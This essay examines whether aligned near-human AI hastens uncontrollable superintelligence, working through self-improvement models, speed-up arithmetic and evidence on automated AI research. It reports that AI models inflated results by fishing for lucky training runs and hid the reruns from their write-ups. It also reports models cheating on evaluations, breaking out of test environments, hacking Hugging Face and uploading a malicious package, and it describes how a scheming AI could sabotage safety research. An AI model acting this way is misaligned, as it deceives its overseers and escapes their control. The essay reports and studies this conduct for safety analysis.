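# Does building aligned near-human AI shorten the path to uncontrollable superintelligence?

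## What is the claim, and what does "shortening the path" mean?

A near-human AI performs at or slightly above the level of top human experts in most intellectual work, including AI research. It could do capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able, and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems, including stronger future ones, reliably do what people want, and to check that they do. Some people who study the risks of advanced AI think a trustworthy near-human system is the best available tool for making its successors safe. Others expect it mainly to bring those successors sooner, before anyone knows how to control them.

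### Terms

An AI system is aligned if it reliably tries to do what its developers and users legitimately want and has no hidden aims of its own. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It is uncontrollable if it can act against human wishes in ways that humans cannot prevent or reverse. Because this definition concerns only what a system can do, a superintelligence could be both aligned and uncontrollable, and people would then depend entirely on its alignment being real. The feared outcome is a superintelligence that is both uncontrollable and misaligned.

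*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) draws the lines elsewhere. It uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at roughly the level of the median human, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts, such as tens of thousands of them working on a single problem for ten years. It places a system at human-expert level between the two, and near-human AI belongs there. The upper boundary is blurry because developers can copy software, and a very large number of near-human copies working together might already come close to ASI in this sense.

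As of December 2026, AI does much of this work but not all of it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code the company merges. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

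### Where the question comes from

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This loop, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems that do the same in turn, is now usually called recursive self-improvement.

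Good wanted the machine built early because he thought human survival depended on it, and he gave better-than-even odds that it would exist before the end of the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations. But he said it would be the last invention people need ever make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good hoped to learn about control from the same machine that would set off the explosion. Under the later plans for near-human AI, people would learn this one step earlier, from a system whose work human experts still have some chance of checking.

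In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably prevent a technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but that people can affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others, a policy he called differential technological development. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many independent powers had the weapons. He considered a development neutral for security if it advanced offence and defence equally, unless a responsible country made it.

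Near-human AI is hard to place in this scheme because the same system advances both the technologies to hurry and the ones to slow. The principle also doesn't settle which group a given technology belongs in. In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence itself among the technologies to hurry, arguing that people would have to face its dangers eventually and that it would help with other risks. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of his 2014 book, lists slowing machine superintelligence as a policy for decision-makers to weigh.

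The plan to have near-human AI do alignment research took its present form in 2022, when Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimum viable product" for alignment. This would be a system just aligned and capable enough to speed up the research needed to align stronger systems. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, but it could work faster than they do and try more things in parallel. Leike also found it much easier to recognise a promising alignment idea than to come up with one. But he acknowledged that day-to-day empirical alignment research looks a lot like ordinary machine-learning research, so a system that speeds up alignment research may be only a small step from one that speeds up AI progress even more.

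A year later, OpenAI turned the idea into a company programme with *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Its goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and gave itself four years. It admitted that it had no way to control a superintelligence, because existing techniques rely on human supervision and people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised that admission but responded to the plan with "Oh no", pointing out that a human-level automated alignment researcher is an AGI.

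### The two cases

Those who think that near-human AI shortens the path to uncontrollable superintelligence start from this overlap in skills. A system that can do expert alignment research can very probably do expert capabilities research, and developers have strong commercial reasons to use it that way. New systems may then arrive faster than people can examine them. AISI warns that such speed-ups could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. Giving the safety work to AI as well may not solve this problem. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, sees something close to a contradiction in fully automated alignment research. Building the automated researcher would be people's last piece of alignment work, and he doubts that they can do it well without a clear idea of what they are preparing for. If recursive self-improvement goes ahead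 anyway, he would rather have such a system than not, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary", a desperate long shot.

On the opposing side, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of labour. If AI speeds up capabilities research while alignment research still depends on slow and scarce human labour, humans will probably run out of time. Avoiding this requires either a great deal of capability restraint (deliberately slowing or stopping the development of stronger AI) or speeding up alignment research too. Carlsmith also argues that building a near-human alignment researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People who could build the superintelligence unaided could therefore build the researcher first and have its help with the remaining work. There may also be scenarios in which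 people can build only the researcher unaided.

This seems right as a claim about difficulty, but it does not settle the question of timing. The detour also produces an expert capabilities researcher, and Carlsmith himself lists running out of time, even after building the alignment researcher, among the serious ways to fail. The two sides are closer than they sound on one point. Conitzer's objection applies most strongly to what Carlsmith calls "hand-off", where people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe and good, and Carlsmith does not think that using near-human alignment researchers requires hand-off. People could continue to evaluate the work and step in when they find a problem, though it is unclear how well they could do that at machine speed.

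### The arithmetic of two speed-ups

"Shortening the path" can mean that superintelligence arrives sooner, or that it arrives with less of the alignment work done. Faster capabilities research almost automatically causes the first. Whether it causes the second depends on how much alignment research also speeds up.

Suppose that superintelligence is $T_c$ years of capabilities work away at today's pace, and that learning to align it takes $T_s$ years of alignment work at today's pace. Near-human AI then speeds up the two jobs by factors $c$ and $s$. Superintelligence arrives after $T_c/c$ years and the means of aligning it after $T_s/s$ years, so alignment is ready in time only if

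$$\frac{T_s}{s} \le \frac{T_c}{c}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{s}{c} \ge \frac{T_s}{T_c}.$$

With the invented values $T_c = 5$ and $T_s = 10$, alignment is twice as big a job, so it needs at least twice the speed-up.

| $c$ | $s$ | Superintelligence arrives after | Alignment is ready after | Alignment is late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI help) | 1 | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years |
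| 5 | 5 | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 10 | 1 year | 1 year | just in time |
| 5 | 2 | 1 year | 5 years | 4 years |

Equal speed-ups do not change the order of arrival. With $c = s = 5$, alignment still comes second, and if it had been the smaller job to begin with ($T_s = 3$, say), it would still come first. But equal speed-ups do change how much time is available. The pause that alignment research would need in order to catch up shrinks from five years to one, which is a point in favour of near-human AI, since a one-year pause is easier to imagine than a five-year one. But everything that AI cannot speed up loses four fifths of its time. If a legislature needs three years to pass and enforce a law on AI development, it finishes two years early in the first row of the table and two years late in all the others, including the one where the alignment work is done. Bostrom's verdict that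 a development helping both sides equally is neutral is therefore correct about the order of events but not about the time available.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call this asymmetric acceleration: speeding up technology in effect slows down whatever does not speed up with it. They illustrate a tenfold acceleration by imagining the same century of technological change with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. For the fivefold case in the table, it would be about three hours and twenty minutes. They think AI advisers might help people decide faster, but some limits are firmer. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026), in a passage Conitzer quotes, notes that more intelligence cannot bring an election forward from the date a constitution sets.

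This illustration leaves out much of what makes the question hard. The factors $c$ and $s$ would not stay constant, since each improvement in the systems could raise them further. The value 5 is also well above the recent record if METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, is right that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed within a year (reported by Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). Nobody knows $T_s$, and Carlsmith allows that even unlimited research at top-human level may not be enough, in which case no value of $s$ helps. The two jobs are not separate, because researchers can do some alignment work only on stronger models, which capabilities research has to produce first, and some alignment methods make models more useful for everything else. The formula covers only one developer and leaves out its choices about how to split computing power between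 the jobs and whether to pause. It also assumes that people can tell when the alignment work is finished.

Lukas Finnveden, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was similarly unsure in a 2023 piece that also estimated how much alignment work a leading developer could do with its head start. He wrote that someone who had only considered AI speeding up capabilities research should take it as good news that AI could also speed up alignment research. But he did not know what the net effect on the probability of catastrophe would be for someone considering both at once.

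### Three comparisons

People disagree partly because they are comparing different things. If somebody is going to build a near-human system this year whatever anyone else does, an aligned system is plainly better for alignment research than a misaligned one. Carlsmith describes how a scheming AI, one that covertly and strategically pursues aims its developers did not intend, might sabotage the safety research it produces or withhold good research it could do. Either would lower $s$ in the notation above, possibly below 1. But an aligned system being better than a misaligned one is not a reason to build one this year.

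The effect of delaying near-human AI depends on what people do in the meantime. Suppose $c = s = 5$ still holds and near-human AI comes two years later. If capabilities research stops for those two years while alignment research continues at its ordinary pace, 5 years of capabilities work and 8 years of alignment work remain, instead of 5 and 10, and alignment is about seven months late instead of a year. If both continue at their ordinary pace, 3 and 8 years of work remain, and alignment is still a year late. Superintelligence then arrives after 2.6 years instead of one, which gives legislators more time but doesn't help alignment catch up with capabilities. Conitzer is mostly asking whether to start recursive self-improvement at all. Carlsmith's most urgent passages concern what to do if AI-driven capabilities research takes off, which is one reason both can sound right.

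The length of the delay also depends on who abstains. If one developer abstains and a rival six months behind carries on at the same speed, superintelligence arrives about six months later than it otherwise would, and the alignment research that the abstaining developer would have done with its system may never happen. If every developer abstains, $c$ falls back towards 1 and most of the five years return. Conitzer reports that some people at an AI safety meeting in October 2026 described the situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which all would be better off if nobody started recursive self-improvement but each does better by starting. Others there rejected the description. Either way, a company's claim that rivals would take its place is a reason against stopping alone, but not against an agreement under which the rivals stop too.

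## How much does near-human AI speed up the building of stronger AI?

Developers already use AI for capabilities research, so we can begin to measure $c$, the factor by which AI speeds up that research. Today's systems are weaker researchers than near-human AI would be, so their effect gives a rough lower bound on $c$ for near-human AI. People disagree about whether the speed-up would compound, with each improvement in AI bringing the next one sooner. AI could double the speed of research without speeding it up any further, or its contribution could start to compound while still too small to notice.

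### How the feedback works

Developers make models stronger by spending more computing power on training and by finding better algorithms, which here means any improvement in method. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power, or a higher capability with the same amount. The gains have been large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026.

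Developers can use near-human AI as a researcher to help build stronger AI. They train a model with the best algorithms they have, use it to look for better ones, and train the next model with what they find. If the new model is a better researcher than the old one, the next round of improvements comes faster. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more effort.

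Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, give a condition for the feedback to win. They state it in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. Write $A$ for the efficiency of existing algorithms, $\dot A$ for the rate at which researchers improve it, and $C$ for the capability of AI. With human labour and computing power held constant, progress in algorithms keeps accelerating if

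$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{\dot A,C} > 1.$$

The first term is the direct effect of past progress on further progress. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below 1, which is why steady progress there has required ever more researchers. The product of the two elasticities is AI's contribution. They multiply because better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up discovery. If 1% better algorithms give 0.5% more capability, and 1% more capability gives 0.8% faster discovery, AI adds 0.4. The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage of $A$. If $A$ rises by 1% and discovery speeds up by 1%, the growth rate stays the same, and if discovery speeds up by more, the growth rate rises.

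The table uses invented numbers for a developer whose staff and computing power never grow and whose algorithms take 12 months to double in efficiency for the first time.

| Case | Direct effect | Loop through AI | Sum | Months for each of the first four doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 12, 18, 28, 42 | 100 |
| AI helps, sum below 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 60 |
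| AI helps, sum above 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 12, 10, 9, 8 | 39 |

AI can speed up progress considerably even when the sum is below 1. In the middle row, progress still slows down, but AI cuts the time for four doublings from 100 months to 60. In the last row, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If that continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years.

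Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field literally expects growth to reach infinity at a finite date. Such a prediction shows only that the equation must stop describing reality before then. Ord also shows that this kind of growth requires the generation time (the time for one trip around the loop) to shrink rapidly towards zero. If training and checking a new model always takes at least three months, there are at most four generations a year, however good each one is at research. Growth could still be faster than exponential. Under $\dot A = A \log A$, for example, $A$ outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date.

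A separate model leads to nearly the same threshold. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder, and calls the result a reproduction number, as in epidemiology. When this number is above 1, a small gain in AI's research ability grows from one development cycle to the next. More staff or computing power can speed up progress without changing the number, and a developer can cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate. Rapid improvement on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer has crossed it. The length of the development cycle also limits how fast the gain can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the extra gain cannot double faster than about every ten months, whatever the developer spends.

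In Burtsev's model, a group of developers can also be above the threshold when none of them is above it alone, because improvements spread between companies. For example, if each of two developers gets 0.7 from its own feedback and 0.4 from the other's, together they reach 1.1.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

To put numbers on their condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product of three quantities:

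$$\text{return to research} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1,$$

where $R$ is total research effort, combining human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power for experiments. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks and on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. On this scale $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is about 6.5. That leaves $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, which must exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15. In other words, each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

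Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies had not established by then that AI helped engineers at all, but Anthropic's staff have since reported that using Claude makes them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made researchers more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration was not self-sustaining over this period, but they think the return per point is rising and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

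This conclusion is fragile, as they largely acknowledge. The fourfold gain is self-reported and probably too high, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. The threshold is just as uncertain. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is a 2024 estimate for the first stage of training only. Other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list include 2.5-fold a year for large models and tenfold a year for the whole development process. With everything else unchanged, the 2.5-fold estimate raises the threshold to about 18%, while the tenfold estimate lowers it to about 7%, below the observed 9%, which would reverse the conclusion.

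The calculation has other problems, some of which could make acceleration look too easy and others too hard. Research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. That would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest point may be worth more. The calculation also leaves out the revenue and investment that better AI brings in, which pay for more computing power and data to improve AI further. Including such economic loops makes acceleration easier to reach, though Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger ones to work more slowly than the software loop.

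Even a sum above 1 might not last. Suppose that training a model has two stages that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress on that stage may be explosive, but once it costs almost nothing, overall efficiency has only doubled and further gains depend on the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help optimise algorithms, from the broad ones that matter elsewhere, and think a self-sustaining acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term.

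### Speed on well-defined work

Much of the evidence on how AI changes research inside a company comes from Anthropic, which published internal figures in June 2026. Claude wrote a few per cent of merged code before the coding tool Claude Code appeared in February 2025, and over 80% in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, though elsewhere the same piece gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and ignores its quality. Some of the code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes may well be useful, but they did not bring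 Anthropic four years closer to a stronger model.

The fourfold gain comes from a March poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have pursued anyway. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

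Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Code used in practice often has less room for improvement. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, code that already runs at 50% efficiency can only get twice as fast.

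Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI did less total work, measured in running time, than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot. The company expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures.

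METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic's summary, this length was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four. But METR is running out of suitable tasks, and could say only that Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated. According to R&D World, discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of its figures for the model as robust.

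METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, describes a better-controlled pilot study. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Cunningham and colleagues had asked for this kind of trial because it measures the value of additional capability, whereas most studies compare AI with no AI. A gain of 1.8 times would meet their 15% threshold if the two models were no more than about four index points apart. However, AI is unusually good at making code faster, and results from a single day of this work are a poor guide to months of research.

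### Judgement in open-ended research

Most of these figures concern work with a clear goal. Someone also has to decide which questions to pursue, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic tested this ability on 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026, all points where a researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which was also shown how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

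These moments favour the model because Anthropic chose them for the researchers' mistakes. In a control set of 127 moments where the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two sets are typical of bad and good moments, letting the model decide everything would beat the researchers only if they chose badly more than two thirds of the time. A researcher who could pick out the model's good suggestions would gain much more, but that takes the same judgement as choosing a good next move. The improvement from 51% to 64% in five months is perhaps the more important result.

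*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether AI could carry a whole project from idea to result. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that shapes a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for training, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

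Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Their records show that they knew the effect this would have. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably knew the human method from their training data but still did not match it. Astra came closest with a partial copy of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad results. So the models had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with a new one.

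*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent got one question, six days, $3,000 of AI usage, and computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

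The agents understood the questions and began with ideas close to the authors' own, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. They had AI reviewers check their drafts, which caught many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software failed in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are a very small sample, and the human authors knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues nevertheless describe the work's quality as unambiguously poor.

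Developers have since released stronger models, but the gap has not closed. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models scored an average of 65% on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do regularly, including planning research projects. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these two newer models and four others all fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In OpenAI's data, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and very little of what agents produced was high-level planning. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that chose their own questions and produced finished papers, but AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty low.

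### What could hold the loop back?

AI can produce ideas and code much faster than developers can add chips, and most ideas in AI research need to be tested in experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other training outside the final runs for its products. If more researchers are of little use without more experiments, a vast AI workforce would spend most of its time waiting for hardware. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far researchers and computing power can substitute for each other, but their results were inconclusive. There is also evidence that improvements in algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. Some improvements may therefore help only in larger training runs, and without more hardware the gains would eventually stop.

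One reply is that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected to build them, and might find different ones with a fixed supply of chips. Another is that the supply isn't fixed, since the computing capacity of the world's AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied whether automated AI research could cause an intelligence explosion through software improvements alone. They estimated that past progress in AI algorithms did not meet the threshold for one without additional feedback, which automated researchers could supply.

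Ord explains the mathematics used in recent models of this kind. Once AI can do research as well as people, the amount of research labour depends on how many copies the hardware can run, and more efficient algorithms allow more copies. With the hardware fixed, the equation becomes

$$\dot A = k\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

$\lambda$ measures how much more gets done when more researchers work in parallel. It is at most 1, because they duplicate some of each other's work. $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Growth is explosive if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. The return to research, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 1, is $\lambda/\beta$ in this notation, so their estimate places a fully automated, software-only loop almost exactly on the boundary. A fixed supply of computing power for experiments would push the loop below the boundary. But the equation counts only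 the number of AI researchers, and increases in their intelligence would push the loop above it. Limited computing power is a good reason to doubt an explosion on fixed hardware, but a weaker reason to doubt a several-fold speed-up while the supply of chips is still growing.

Human review is another limit. Anthropic's engineers now merge so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck, and the inflated write-ups in Epoch AI's experiment suggest that people have to check research results just as carefully. AI can do some of this checking. Anthropic already runs an automated reviewer on every proposed change to its code, and in a retrospective test it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automation could give researchers more time for oversight, or could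 erode the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors.

A developer can also remove this bottleneck by checking less, so the size of $c$ is partly a choice. The highest values occur when humans least understand what the AI has built.

Research judgement may be the hardest of these limits to assess. Anthropic argues that rare breakthroughs matter less than they seem to, because most progress in AI consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is already good at that. It also thinks judgement may be another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. Recent work in mathematics supports this to some extent, because it shows that AI can find new ideas. Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI used AI to construct a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, showing that a solution can become infinite in finite time when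 an outside force acts on the fluid.

A computer can check whether a proof is valid, but whether an experiment was worth running is often clear only much later. This makes judgement about which experiments to run harder to train and test than the ability to write proofs. AI could make up for poor judgement by trying far more experiments, as long as each one needs little computing power. When experiments need a lot, poor judgement makes the shortage of computing power worse.

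### How large is the speed-up, and does it need full automation?

A rule from computing called Amdahl's law connects the speed of single tasks with the speed of the whole. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

If AI makes three quarters of the work four times as fast, the whole goes about 2.3 times as fast. This is close to METR's judgement that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. It also shows how a fourfold gain on people's own tasks can produce a much smaller gain overall. The calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes that the mix of work stays the same. In practice, people can move to the work AI does badly, and developers can change their methods to need less of that work.

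The evidence suggests that today's systems speed up AI development at the leading developers by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.5. The staff poll's figure of 4 looks like an upper limit. Nobody can measure the factor for near-human AI yet, but the formula shows roughly what different values would require. A fivefold speed-up, as in the earlier arithmetic, requires AI to make nine tenths of the work about ten times faster. A speed-up above tenfold requires AI to accelerate more than nine tenths of the work, including most of the waiting for experiments and the checking of results. A system as good as the best human experts could plausibly speed up development three to ten times while people still set directions and review the work. That range is an extrapolation, and scarce computing power could keep the true value near the bottom of it.

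Forecasts also vary widely. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. In 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

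AI already speeds up the building of stronger AI considerably without full automation. Self-sustaining acceleration may not need full automation either. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive for it depends on how strongly each round of progress feeds into the next, and in Burtsev's model people can remain involved if they evaluate and adopt AI's contributions efficiently. Full automation would remove the limit that the human share of the work places on $c$, but it would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because ideas could still get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

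## Does making the system aligned speed things up further?

A near-human system speeds up capabilities research only as far as developers can use its results and are willing to let it work. Both conditions depend on alignment as well as ability. People have to check a misaligned system's work more closely, and a developer who knows about the misalignment has a reason to keep the system away from important research. Aligning the system reduces both obstacles, so part of the speed-up that people attribute to near-human ability comes from alignment.

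### An aligned system is a more useful researcher

In an invented example, a research project takes people 100 hours, 80 to do the work and 20 to check it, and near-human AI does the work ten times as fast. If people check the AI's results as they would a colleague's, the project takes 28 hours, which is 3.6 times as fast. If they suspect the system of gaming its tests and spend 40 hours checking, the project takes 48 hours and is only 2.1 times as fast. If they trust the system enough to spot-check for five hours, the project takes 13 hours and is 7.7 times as fast. The system is equally able in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the time people spend checking.

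The suspicion would be reasonable today, because both models inflated their results in Epoch AI's test. An aligned system's work would still need some checking, since honest researchers also make mistakes, but the system would at least point out the parts it was unsure of.

*Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress*, a blog post, argues that practical alignment work has always sped up AI progress. For example, training from human feedback, proposed in 2017, made language models useful products five years later. The post predicts that alignment work will also make automated researchers useful, because research is hard to evaluate and an AI can exploit its evaluators in many ways. If developers could not solve this problem, the first automated researchers would try to deceive people, get caught fairly easily, and be useless. The post argues that this would be a good outcome because it would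 leave more time to prepare.

That seems too hopeful about capabilities research, where a lot of the output is easy to score. If a misaligned system speeds up training code and the code still passes its checks, the developer has faster code. Misalignment does the most damage where people can't easily tell good work from bad, as in much alignment research.

### Alignment removes a reason to hold back

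In November 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, argued that successful work on some alignment problems may do harm. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, so that they probably won't deploy a system, or allow others to, while the problem is unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may allow deployment without noticing it. Solving the legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

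For example, suppose a powerful system will be ready in two years, and researchers will solve its legible problems in three years and its illegible ones in six. Leaders will deploy the system at year three, and it will run for three years with problems they can't see. Solving the legible problems a year sooner would lengthen that period to four years, while solving the illegible ones a year sooner would shorten it to two. Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, since leaders will then wait for the solution.

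When a near-human system breaks into other companies' computers, the problem is legible. The problems Dai calls illegible include whether AI is competent at philosophy, which Dai thinks AI-assisted safety research requires, and whether the power AI gives people would corrupt them. A company could stop the break-ins and hand its research over to the system without answering either question.

One reader replied that Dai overestimates leaders' caution, and that competitive pressure would make them deploy the system even if they could plainly see a 20% chance of catastrophe. If so, leaders in the example would deploy after two years whatever state the system was in. Solving the legible problems sooner would then make the system safer without bringing deployment forward, and Dai's argument would fail.

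Another reply is that legibility comes in degrees, as Dai acknowledges. A company's researchers may understand a problem well while its directors have only heard of it and legislators don't know about it. Such a problem is more likely to lead to extra monitoring or a short delay than to stop deployment altogether, so solving it brings deployment forward by less than a year. Work on legible problems can also help with less legible ones. Dai credits Paul Christiano, who pioneered training from human feedback, with the view that aligning current models builds knowledge and skills needed to align much stronger ones. Dai responds that there may be even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

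Events in 2026 support both replies to some extent. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that AI models broke out of their test environments and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. These problems were about as easy to recognize as they could be. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic responded by slowing or pausing some training and releases, but that neither stopped altogether. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks substantial in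 an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

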